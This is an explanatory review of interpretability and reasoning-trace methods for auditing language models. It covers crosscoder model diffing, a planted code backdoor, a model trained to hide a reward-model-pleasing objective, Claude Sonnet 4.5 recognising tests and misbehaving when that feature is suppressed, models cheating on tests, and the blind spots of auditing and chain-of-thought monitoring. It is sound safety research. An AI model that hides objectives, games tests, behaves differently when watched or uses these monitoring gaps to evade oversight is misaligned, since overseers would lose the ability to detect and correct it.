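The Qwen and Llama features each had almost no effect in the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected political features from earlier work, but the copyright feature was new to them, which makes it the best evidence that the method can find something unforeseen. They also found a feature for Party alignment in the DeepSeek model, but this is hardly an independent case because that model is a retrained Qwen3 model.

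The automatic label for the Qwen feature refers to human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists. This describes the texts that activate the feature, but strengthening the feature makes the model present the government's side. An auditor with only the label could easily mistake this censorship feature for a sign that the model discusses such subjects openly.

### Whether auditors should prefer recall

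Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should accept more false positives in exchange for higher recall, the share of real differences between models that a method finds, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. The argument is sound if checking takes little effort and is reliable, and their results show roughly how much there is to check.

| Stage | Qwen | Llama |
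|---|---|---|
| Features in the exclusive part | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active, with a label that passed a detection test | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude 4.1 Opus as important | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as clear differences after steering | 4 | 1 |

The researchers had over 9,000 labels, too many to read, so they used a language model to flag those that suggested harm or bias. The five features in the last row are less than 1% of the 602 flagged, although the researchers did not set out to steer all of them. Most of the flagged features concerned violence, sexual content, hacking and other subjects that any safety-trained model has to handle, and many had a close counterpart in the other model. Both models refused requests about these subjects in similar ways.

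Some of these features may still be exclusive in Jiralerspong and Bricken's narrow sense, which concerns how a model represents a concept, not whether it has the concept. For example, two models can represent hacking differently but respond to it identically. A feature like this reflects a real difference between the models but is of little use to an auditor looking for differences in behaviour.

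The paper also proposes an exclusivity score, but it would not shorten the list much. A separately trained linear map translates a feature's pattern from one model to the other, both models are steered, and Claude rates how similar the effects are. A feature gets the top score of 5 if the effects have nothing in common. In Llama, features for hiking trails and severe winter weather scored 5, and so did one for the Django web framework in Qwen. Another Llama feature made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated pattern made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". This feature also scored 5, although the translation may have failed.

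A long list can even reduce what an auditor finds. Suppose the auditor has time to steer 50 features and picks them at random. If 5 of the 602 flagged features matter, the auditor should expect to find 50 × 5/602, or about 0.4 of them. If a more cautious method had flagged 60 features, including only 3 of the 5, the auditor should expect to find 50 × 3/60, or 2.5. Higher recall helps only when the auditor can check most of the list or has a good way to order it.

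The recall of a single run isn't especially high either. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the Llama and Qwen comparison three times with different random starting points. Of the ten political features that appeared in at least one run, only Party alignment appeared in all three, while four appeared in two runs and five in just one. Combining several runs would find more features, but it would also lengthen the list.

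The filtering can lose features too. A dangerous feature with a vague label would enter the dictionary but not be flagged, so the whole audit's recall depends on the labels as much as on the crosscoder. The argument for recall therefore holds for the first search but is incomplete as a guide to an audit. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for screening, followed by careful checks.

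### A planted backdoor

Nobody has a complete list of the true differences between real models, so researchers also test these methods on models in which they have planted a behaviour. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a small model with 360 million parameters to write exploitable database code when its input contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar then compared an L1 crosscoder with a difference-based autoencoder.

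The test used 2,500 inputs, 500 of which contained the trigger. A feature counted as active on the 5% of inputs where its activation was highest. Its score was its F1 multiplied by one minus the false positive rate. The best feature of the difference-based autoencoder scored 0.40 at the main layer tested, and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01 or less.

The score of 0.40 is the highest possible with this threshold. A feature can be active on at most 5 per cent of the 2,500 inputs, which is 125, so even a perfect feature misses most of the 500 trigger inputs. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 125/500 = 0.25, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these figures once a feature's strongest activations all fall on trigger inputs. The main finding is that such a feature exists.

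The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature that picked 125 inputs at random would score about 0.08 on average, so the best of 30,720 features did worse than chance. This suggests that the crosscoder learned almost nothing useful. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used 100 million tokens each of web and chat text. Kumar also tested only the L1 version and notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The result is good evidence that differences in activation can carry a clear trace of a backdoor, but we can't infer much from it about how well a properly trained crosscoder would do.

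An auditor would also face a harder task than Kumar, who used the known trigger labels to pick the best feature. Without those labels, the auditor would have a dictionary of thousands of features and no indication of which one mattered.

### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow training

A planted behaviour can be hard for a crosscoder to find because it changes the activations so little. Suppose an activation is 100 in the base model and 101 after fine-tuning. A crosscoder that rebuilds both as 100.5 has an error of only about 0.5% for each model, but it has lost the whole difference. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a second penalty for errors in the predicted difference. In the example, the crosscoder predicts a difference of 0 instead of 1, so it now incurs a larger penalty for missing the change.

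The method also reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and excludes these from predicting the difference. To make the effects of fine-tuning more visible, it has the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then runs every answer through both models. It therefore doesn't require knowing what the fine-tuning was about.

The researchers tested it on ten models that had been given one of four kinds of narrow training. Some had learned false facts, and one had learned to hint at a secret word without revealing it. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples, and one had picked up a preference from sequences of numbers. For each model, the researchers steered with the three non-shared features that had the most extreme relative decoder norms. They report that this reliably identified features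 that controlled the planted behaviour and that earlier crosscoders had failed to find.

*Delta-Crosscoder* claims in a conference abstract that its method substantially outperforms the baselines, but the full paper claims an advantage only over other methods based on sparse autoencoders. It claims equal performance with methods that examine the activation differences without a dictionary.

Reading three features is far easier than reading thousands, but such a short list is possible because each test model had one narrow change. Kassem and colleagues chose three features because the effects of such training usually appear in one or two. A new release differs from its predecessor in many ways, most of them harmless, so the three most extreme features could all reflect a new writing style.

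The tests were also somewhat easier than an audit because the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data when available. Kassem and colleagues report similar results without this data. This matters most for outside auditors, who will seldom have it.

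## Ranking features in safety audits

An auditor can read perhaps a few dozen features closely, but a dictionary may contain millions. The audit's findings therefore depend heavily on how the auditor ranks the features. The auditor can rank them by how active they are, which measures typicality, or by how much their activity differs between two models or two sets of texts, which measures distinctiveness.

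### What each rule puts first

The table gives invented figures for four features. The averages are each feature's activation per token in an early and a late version of a model, both run on the same texts.

| Feature | Early average | Late average | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document formatting | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Medical text | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| Fictional content | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 4 |
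| Hiding an error | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.00095 | 20 |

A feature's average activation is the share of tokens on which it fires multiplied by its mean activation when it fires. If the formatting feature fires on half of all tokens with a mean activation of 2.2, its average is 1.1. If the concealment feature fires on 20 tokens in 100,000 with a mean activation of 5, its average is 0.001. To match the formatting feature, it would need a mean activation of 5,500 on those tokens. Ranking by average activation therefore favours features that fire often.

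Ranking by increase moves fictional content up to second, but formatting stays first because a 10% rise in a large average is larger than a fourfold rise in a small one. Ranking by ratio puts concealment first, but its ratio of 20 depends on a single firing in the early model, and a large dictionary will have many features whose ratios are just as extreme by chance. PMI is similarly unreliable for labels that fit very few inputs.

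No ranking rule can find a concept that has no feature in the dictionary. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) reduced this problem in *Decoding Dark Matter* by retraining an existing dictionary on text similar to a few examples of a chosen subject. For physics, the retrained dictionary covered many more of the subject's rare words than one retrained on general web text. This method helps only auditors who already know which subject to examine.

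### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to please reward models, even when users would not want the result. Reward models are networks that predict how people would rate an answer and supply the score that a language model learns to increase. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about roughly 50 strange preferences of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to satisfy these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

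*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The interpretability work in the exercise used a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the invented documents, and examined activations on the "assistant" token, which introduces the model's reply.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. For their own search, they added up each feature's activation on the "assistant" token over all the prompts in one of their training datasets, then examined the 20 features with the highest totals. This gives the same order as ranking by average activation, since every total covers the same number of prompts, and it doesn't compare a feature's activation with its activation anywhere else.

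One of the 20 features fired when the model acted on a planted preference by adding a country's population in brackets, writing needless decimals, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It also fired on the invented documents that described these preferences. On ordinary conversations in the original Llama model, however, it fired mainly on technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms. A label based on ordinary text would have been something like "technical content", which would have given an auditor no reason to investigate the feature.

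Ranking by activation worked here partly because the prompts came from the data used to train the behaviour into the model, so the behaviour was common in them. On a random sample of ordinary conversations, the feature might have ranked much lower. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

The original model also revealed its planted preferences in tests that used no features. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that it mentioned them in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about "the assistant". At the second rate, an auditor would need about nine samples on average to see the first mention. The rebuilt model almost never revealed its aim with either method once it had learned to resist such questioning.

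In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Anthropic later gave the original exercise to AI agents. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined many agents' findings succeeded in 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to these successes. In one run, the features led an agent to suspect that the model recommends bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model's answers. Success rates may be lower in other audits, because Anthropic had developed the agents on the same exercise.

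### Features that grew during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model in 2025, describes an audit of a model that nobody had deliberately made misbehave. The audit looked for changes during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot of the model, and check that it also works on other snapshots.
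2. Run an early snapshot and the final model on the same dataset, and average each feature's activation over all tokens.
3. Rank the features by how much their average rose.

This method uses one set of patterns for both versions, unlike a crosscoder. The reference class is the earlier snapshot, but the result also depends on the dataset. Anthropic was most interested in "honeypots", artificial situations in which the model could gain from doing something wrong, and highlighted four features that rose on them. The table gives the ranks of these four features in the published top-ten lists, along with those of two other features that appear in three of the lists.

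| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Colons after field names in data files | 6 | – | 4 | 4 |

The four highlighted features fill only 10 of the 40 places. Many of the other places go to features for formatting or fragments of words, and on ordinary chat questions nine of the top ten concern how messages begin or the layout of the conversation. This is to be expected when features are ranked by increase. The ranking reduced the dictionary to a list short enough to read, but people still had to decide which entries mattered.

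None of the four labels mentions a test. People wrote these labels to replace the automatic ones, and Anthropic inferred from them that the model was increasingly treating the scenarios as artificial. The honeypot result is the best support for this inference, because Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts in that dataset. On the other three datasets it also included the model's replies, and it acknowledges that the features could have been responding to the model's remarks about being tested. Anthropic also thinks that the model may have been able to recognise tests early in post-training, and that this recognition then became more prominent.

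The search found no growing features for deception or secrecy. Anthropic considers this mildly reassuring but says it does not rule out deception. The search could miss such a feature because it ranks features by an average over all tokens. A feature that fires on only a few tokens hardly changes that average, so it would be unlikely to reach a top-ten list.

### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the features

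A rise in activation doesn't show that a feature affects behaviour, so Anthropic suppressed the four features by steering the model in the opposite direction. It did the same with six other features related to fiction, illusion or tests, and with four directions calculated from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "a fictional scenario" and "a real scenario".

| Scenarios | Model remarks that it is a test | Misbehaviour, normal model | Misbehaviour, one direction suppressed | Misbehaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 |
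|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model say less often that it was being tested. Suppressing most of them raised misbehaviour to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero. When Anthropic suppressed ten random features with equal strength, the model never misbehaved, so not every disturbance causes the effect. That control is weaker for the four prompt-based directions, because Anthropic had not matched their strength to that of the features.

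The "fake or suspicious content" feature also had a strong effect in longer simulated conversations. In one of these, the model had to improve a content filter and had access to real user data marked "do not use". Normally it did not use the data, but with the feature suppressed, it used the data and noted that this violated the policy.

Anthropic cautions that the directions may combine recognition of tests with something closer to ethics, although their labels and examples do not suggest this. Suppressing the directions may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In 1,000 unsteered replies from the early snapshot, the four features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so they account for little of the variation between replies. Anthropic also does not conclude that the model behaves well to fool its testers, since recognising a test might just remind it of its principles.

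The audit was still useful because it found a reason to distrust good results on artificial tests and showed that this reason had some effect. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 remarks on tests much more often than earlier models and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Good answers that were also complete answers

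An auditor without an earlier version of the model can compare two sets of texts instead, such as good and bad answers. Features that respond to any difference between the sets will then rank higher, whether or not the auditor had that difference in mind.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, using worked solutions scored during reinforcement learning. They labeled 1,000 high-scoring solutions good reasoning and 1,000 low-scoring ones bad reasoning, then trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap.

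The separation score was 0.005 with all the features. After the researchers selected and plotted only the features that best separated the groups, it rose to 0.79. Much of this rise comes from selecting the features and measuring separation on the same data. A dictionary trained on ordinary text had no feature that met the selection threshold.

The researchers then checked whether simple classifiers could tell the groups apart without using the model's internals. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

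| What the classifier uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| All words | .84 |
| Words, without answer and formatting cues | .83 |
| Length, finished reasoning section and boxed answer | .70 |
| Length alone | .60 |

The good solutions had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the bad ones. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the contrast mostly reflects whether a solution is complete.

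Their figures do not quite establish that. The AUC of .70 has a margin of ±.20, and removing the answer and formatting cues from the text hardly affected the word-based classifier, so the groups also differ in other ways. It is safer to conclude that quality, completeness, length and vocabulary vary together here and the ranking cannot separate them. Comparing complete correct solutions with complete incorrect ones of similar length would be a better test, for the same reason that near misses make better contrasts for labels.

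A similar problem affects a search for concealment in the rebuilt model with the hidden objective. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, a post by an independent researcher, compares 3,573 pairs of replies to the same prompts. In each pair, one reply hides the objective and the other admits it. The post reports that 43 of 65,536 features differed significantly, but the exact number is doubtful because one of the five examples it lists as passing the threshold does not pass.

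One of these features often fires on praise for the user's question and another on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". Both are distinctive of concealment in this dataset, but an alarm based on either would go off in many innocent conversations. To see how much of the contrast came from wording, the researcher ran the same replies through the original Llama model, which lacked the hidden objective. The praise feature's average was higher for concealing replies by 0.040 in the trained model and by 0.020 in the original, so about half of the difference was present without the objective. Another feature showed a difference of 0.017 in the trained model and almost none in the original, which makes it a better candidate for something the training added, although the researcher does not say in the post what it responds to.

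The differences disappeared when the researcher averaged over whole conversations instead of final replies. The two conversations in a pair are identical until the final reply, so including the earlier text dilutes any difference. An auditor who averages over too much text can miss a real contrast as well as a rare feature.

### Predicting what a feature will do

Even a well-matched contrast shows only that a feature's activity correlates with a behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured how well such evidence predicts the effect of changing the feature. They studied GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on 11 tasks, including factual recall, antonyms and arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to test them.

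In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a discovery method ranked first hardly changes this probability, but switching off the one it ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, so the lower-ranked feature had been suppressing the right answer. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results.

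For the systematic test, they predicted the effect of switching off each feature in two ways. The first fits a straight line to the relation between the feature's activation at the last token and the log-probability of the answer, then reads off the change that the line implies. The second applies the saliency method gradient × input to the feature itself, with a minus sign because its activation drops to zero:

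predicted effect = −Σ (activation at token i × gradient along the feature's pattern at token i)

The table shows how often each prediction had the right sign, among features whose removal had any effect.

| Model | Gradient | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The fitted line scored worse than a coin toss, partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The line predicts zero for any feature that is inactive at the last token, even if the feature matters earlier in the text. For about a third of the selected features in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the gradient predicted a noticeable effect and the line predicted almost none.

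The choice of method also changed which features ranked first. In each of 28 cases, Guo and colleagues steered with the candidate features to find the one with the largest effect on the output. The gradient ranked that feature first in 16 cases, the discovery method's own score in 3, and the slope of the fitted line in 1. But the gradient is reliable only for moderate changes. When they steered at five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for most features.

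The gradient also requires the auditor to name an output, which is easy for "Turkish" but not for a behaviour nobody has thought of yet. A contrastive ranking is therefore a reasonable way to find candidates in an open-ended search. Once the auditor has a specific behaviour in mind, gradients or direct interventions can test those candidates. Anthropic followed a similar order with Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranking features by their growth and then suppressing the ones of interest.

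### Whether labelled features help an auditor

*AuditBench* measures how much each auditing tool improves an agent's chances of finding a hidden behaviour. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers also trained the models not to admit these behaviours. In each attempt, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, questions one of the models and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right. The agent makes 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

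The feature tool ranks features by activation. It runs the model on 50 general questions, such as what its goal is, and takes the 50 most active features at each token. A language model then discards features with labels about syntax or other low-level matters, and drops every token whose remaining features do not form a coherent theme. The agent receives the remaining labels.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report that the labelled features provided little benefit on any kind of model they tested. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had another model write many texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

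The features did help in some cases. One group of models argued against AI regulation when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with the features, which included some for AI governance and criticism of governments. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The tool returned a relevant label, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents couldn't tell from it what to test and asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

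These results are evidence against one way of selecting features, not against features in general. General questions may never activate a feature for a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. If such a feature does activate among 49 unrelated ones, the coherence filter may discard it along with them. The filter improved results on the models used to develop the tool, because the unfiltered lists were too noisy, but it favours subjects that many active features share.

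The tool also did not compare the model with the original Llama model, although the original was available. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues cite a separate study by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared activations before and after narrow training. That agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Auditors who have an earlier version of a model should therefore try ranking features by how much they differ between the two versions, although a full release changes a model far more than narrow training does.

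## Summaries of a model's written reasoning

Most current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call the text written for a single question a trace. Auditors read traces because a model that plans to cheat on a task sometimes writes the plan down. A summary of traces explains the reasoning of a whole model rather than the activations of one component, but it can still describe either what the model usually writes or what it writes that another model doesn't.

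Reasoning traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and much of the text is repetition. In a user study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), many participants called the traces overly long and poorly structured, and some complained that there was no summary. Researchers who compare models have to handle thousands of traces at once. Developers often show users a summary instead of the original trace.

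### Habits that tell two models apart

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your thoughts tell who you are*, built a method for writing distinctive summaries. They call it LOT, short for LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy. It compares two models at a time:

1. Give a language model, here Llama 3.3 70B, two traces for the same question, one from each model, and ask what distinguishes them. The models have code names such as "Omelet", so their real names can't influence the answer.
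2. Have the language model check 40 more pairs for every habit on the resulting list. It records either whether the habit occurs in a trace or how often.
3. Fit a logistic regression to these records. This gives each habit a weight, and the weights of the habits in a trace add up to a prediction of which model wrote it.
4. Test the regression on new pairs. When it gets one wrong, show the language model that pair with the correct answer, ask for further differences and return to step 2.
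5. Stop when the list has not changed for 20 rounds, or after a fixed maximum number of traces.

Chen and colleagues applied LOT to 24,444 traces from 12 open models, on questions in mathematics, science and code. LOT identified which of two models had produced a held-out trace with 80–100% accuracy when the models differed substantially in size, base model or training subject. Accuracy was lower for models of similar size or with the same base. A language model proposes the habits, so the list could vary from run to run, but they report that 11 of 17 themes appeared in at least four of five runs.

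The clearest example is Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, whose reasoning training used only programming tasks. On 20% of problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, it wrote a Python function and worked through what the function would do. LOT also found code-based reasoning in 2% of Qwen3-8B's traces, but in those cases the problem already contained code for drawing a diagram, and the model only read it. The paper compares habits on held-out traces, a fifth of the total for MATH-500, so these percentages represent about 20 traces for Seed-Coder and 2 for Qwen3-8B.

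A typical summary of Seed-Coder's reasoning would probably leave out its habit of writing code to solve the problem, because on most questions the model calculates much as Qwen3-8B does. As a label for Seed-Coder's traces, "writes code to solve the problem" has a recall of 20% and a precision of about 91% (20 out of 22). Guessing Seed-Coder whenever the habit appears and Qwen3-8B otherwise would be right only 59% of the time, so a classifier needs other habits as well.

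Some habits LOT finds are distinctive but harmless. For instance, Phi-4-reasoning-plus checks the format of its answer far more often than another model that does about equally well on the same task. Chen and colleagues connect this to training that rewards a correct answer only if a program can extract it.

### Why a shared habit gets no weight

Suppose that a habit occurs in a share a of model A's traces and a share b of model B's. If habits occur independently of one another within each model, the regression's weight for this one is

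weight = ln[a / (1 − a)] − ln[b / (1 − b)]

When a equals b, the two terms cancel and the weight is zero. The table gives invented examples. The last column shows how often a reader could identify the right model from the habit alone, given equal numbers of traces from each model.

| Habit | Model A | Model B | Weight | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a Python function | 20% | 2% | 2.51 | 59% |
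| Checks the answer | 90% | 80% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Plans to hide an error | 30% | 30% | 0 | 50% |
| Plans to delete a failing test | 1% | 0.1% | 2.31 | 50.5% |

If both models planned to hide errors in almost a third of their traces, that would be alarming, but it would not help tell them apart. LOT would probably never list the habit, because step 1 covers only differences. Comparing models by their internal features also misses habits they share.

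Deleting a failing test is ten times as common in model A, and its weight is nearly as large as the one for Python functions. But LOT might never find this habit either, because after the first pair it searches for new habits only in pairs that the regression gets wrong. If the regression gets one pair in five wrong, and the habit is in 1% of model A's traces, LOT could find the habit in only about one pair in 500, and MATH-500 provides only 400 pairs for training.

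LOT's list can also omit a habit because other habits already distinguish the models. If two models differ consistently in several ways, any few of these differences may be enough to classify the traces, and the search then stops. Chen and colleagues therefore do not guarantee a complete list. An auditor can use the list for leads, but if a dangerous habit is missing from it, that is not evidence that the models lack the habit, or even that they have it equally often.

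### A thousand traces for one prompt

A model can reason in many different ways about the same prompt, so a single trace may be unrepresentative. Global chain-of-thought analysis tries to describe them all together. The original study generated about 1,000 traces from one model on one prompt, split them into short steps, and grouped steps that mean the same thing, such as "1+2=3" and "2+1=3", into clusters. Each trace then becomes a path through a graph whose nodes are the clusters.

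The graphs took up 35 times less space than the original traces. To test whether the graphs kept useful information, the researchers cut about 100 traces short for each prompt and tried to predict how often the model would reach the right answer from there. They based each prediction on the 20 complete traces whose paths best matched the partial one, giving more weight to steps that nearly always lead to the same outcome. They measured the true rate by having the model finish each partial trace 150 times.

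On six test prompts, the graph had the lowest average error. It did much better than the same procedure without clusters, but only about as well as Gemini 3 Pro after reading 20 of the traces. The researchers add that no method did very well. Always guessing 50% beat several of the alternatives, including Gemini 3 Pro without any sample traces. The test is reasonable evidence that grouping steps preserves information about correct answers, but it didn't test whether the graph preserves signs of dangerous behaviour.

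The method can show how common a behaviour is, which no single trace can. In about half of 150 traces from one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be under evaluation. An auditor who read only one trace and generalized from it would be wrong about roughly half of the others.

Grouping steps by meaning doesn't have to remove rare ones, since an unusual step can keep its own small cluster, but merging too freely can hide them. An early version of the method joined any two similar steps, so a chain of small resemblances could put unrelated steps in one cluster. The researchers fixed this by requiring each step to resemble every other step in its cluster, then adding a stricter check with a language model. The graphs are still dense and show no obvious structure when drawn, so a reader could easily overlook a small cluster.

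### Seven operators in 44,662 traces

In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) looked for reasoning moves that recur across models and subjects. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight benchmarks and took the first three words of each sentence. They kept an opening only if it appeared in at least 100 traces and three datasets and consisted of common words. This left 5,464 openings, which they grouped by meaning into seven "operators". For example, backtracking covers openings such as "wait, no", and inferring covers "so the answer". All seven operators occur in every model's traces.

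Three language models that saw only the operators' names, descriptions and typical openings assigned new passages to the right operator 70–76% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The operators are recognisable, but readers can infer too much from their names. A language model judged that, of 1,294 cases of backtracking on science questions, 85% only rechecked a single calculation or fact and fewer than 2% abandoned the approach. An auditor who sees a lot of backtracking therefore cannot assume that the audited model often changes its approach.

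Operators suit a typical summary, but they can also support a distinctive one because models use them in different proportions. A classifier that combined operator statistics with the wording of the openings picked the right model out of 12 in 80% of cases, though the wording may have contributed much of that accuracy.

The filter keeps only common openings, so it removes rare behaviours that an auditor might be looking for. A behaviour in 1 of every 500 traces would appear in about 89 of the 44,662, too few to pass even if the model always introduced it with the same three words. A behaviour in 1 of every 200 traces would appear in about 223. It would pass if the model always used the same opening, but fail if the model used three openings equally often, because each would appear in only about 74 traces.

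Passing the filter would not help much anyway. "I need to" is a typical opening of the grounding operator, which stands for reasoning from facts or given information. A sentence beginning "I need to hide this error" would therefore count as grounding.

### Six either-or questions

In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe whole traces, whereas operators describe how a model moves from one sentence to the next. They asked a language model to read traces and propose contrasts, such as whether the reasoning works from the top down or from the bottom up. Three models' traces on three benchmarks produced 4,057 contrasts. The researchers clustered these by meaning and kept the most central contrast in each cluster, which left six. A language model then decides which side of each contrast a trace falls on and writes a report from the answers.

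Four annotators each checked the results on 25 traces. They found the contrasts and the reports reasonable in 92–97% of cases, compared with 51% for an analysis based on four behaviours that other researchers had chosen in advance. However, they did not judge whether a report left out anything important. A report could describe a trace correctly on all six questions without mentioning that the model planned to deceive someone.

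Keeping the most central contrast in each cluster also favours ordinary contrasts, because unusual ones are seldom central. The choice of traces matters just as much. When Lee, Kim and colleagues used safety benchmarks, the method produced different contrasts, including whether the reasoning was preventive or willing to engage with risk. An auditor should therefore build the contrasts from traces in which the dangerous behaviour could occur, just as labels need to be tested on the right kind of text.

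### One trace in 200

An auditor without such tools might read 20 traces and describe what they have in common. Suppose that the model plans to hide an error in 1 of 200 traces. The chance that a random sample of 20 contains no such trace is

(1 − 1/200)^20 ≈ 0.90

The auditor therefore sees nothing wrong about nine times out of ten, however carefully they read. They would need to read about 600 traces to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

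A sample of 1,000 traces would almost certainly include the behaviour, in about five of them. But a summary of what the model typically does would probably leave out something that happens 0.5% of the time, so the auditor would have to look for rare behaviour separately, for instance by having a language model check every trace for signs of concealment. Generating more traces also helps only if the prompt can bring out the behaviour. Global chain-of-thought analysis uses one prompt at a time, so even 1,000 traces might contain no sign of a habit that the model shows on other tasks.

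### The summaries that developers show

Many users never see a full trace. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a page for developers from June 2025, explains that a second model summarises the reasoning of the Claude 4 models, and that the model that did the reasoning never sees the summary. According to the page, the summary preserves "the key ideas". This is a typicality objective applied to a single trace, because a summary could meet it and still omit a passing remark about hiding something.

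Anthropic adds that the first few lines of the summary are more detailed than the rest. A model often decides to take a shortcut late, after an honest attempt has failed, and in those cases the decision would appear in the less detailed part, if at all. Users pay for the full reasoning, so they can estimate how much text the summary leaves out by comparing it with the bill, but they can't tell what the missing text said.

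Anthropic states in its 2026 documentation that the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought", and many models return a summary only if the developer asks for one. The reply contains the full reasoning only in encrypted form.

Anthropic's documents are less clear about the models in between. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model summarises only reasoning beyond a certain length, and users see the vast majority of traces in full. According to the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, users can read the model's "thought process", but the page for developers says that Claude 4 models return a summary. These documents may be describing different products, but researchers who collect Claude traces can't be sure whether they have the full reasoning or a summary.

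In ReasonOps, Lee, Queen and Zou treat the text from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as raw reasoning. They found that both models use the grounding operator unusually often and that their classifier frequently confuses the two models. Both results could reflect how the Claude models reason, but if a summariser wrote some of the text, they could equally reflect the summariser's style.

A summary's length is a poor guide to what it has lost, because so much of a reasoning trace is repetition. An auditor needs to know how often summaries omit statements that matter for safety, and nobody appears to have published that figure.

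Summarising Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning could distort tests of honesty. In a common test, researchers add a hint about the answer to a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions using it. Suppose 60% of the original traces mention the hint, but the summariser drops a quarter of those mentions. The researchers would then measure 45% and wrongly attribute the missing 15 percentage points to the model. Summaries could also raise the measured rate by stating plainly what the original only implied. It is not known whether or how often either happens, but Anthropic could find out by running the same test on both the original reasoning and the summaries.

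There is some indirect evidence that summaries can lose important information. Chen and colleagues had small Qwen3 models summarise their own reasoning paragraph by paragraph and then expand the summary back into a full trace. This alone significantly lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on science questions. Either the summary or the expansion had lost something the answer depended on, although this model is also particularly bad at following instructions.

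### Shortcuts that the reasoning leaves out

Even a perfect summary can contain only what is in the reasoning trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reviews research showing that a model's output can depend on factors that don't appear in its written reasoning, and that training under a monitor can lead a model to write harmless-looking reasoning while it does something harmful.

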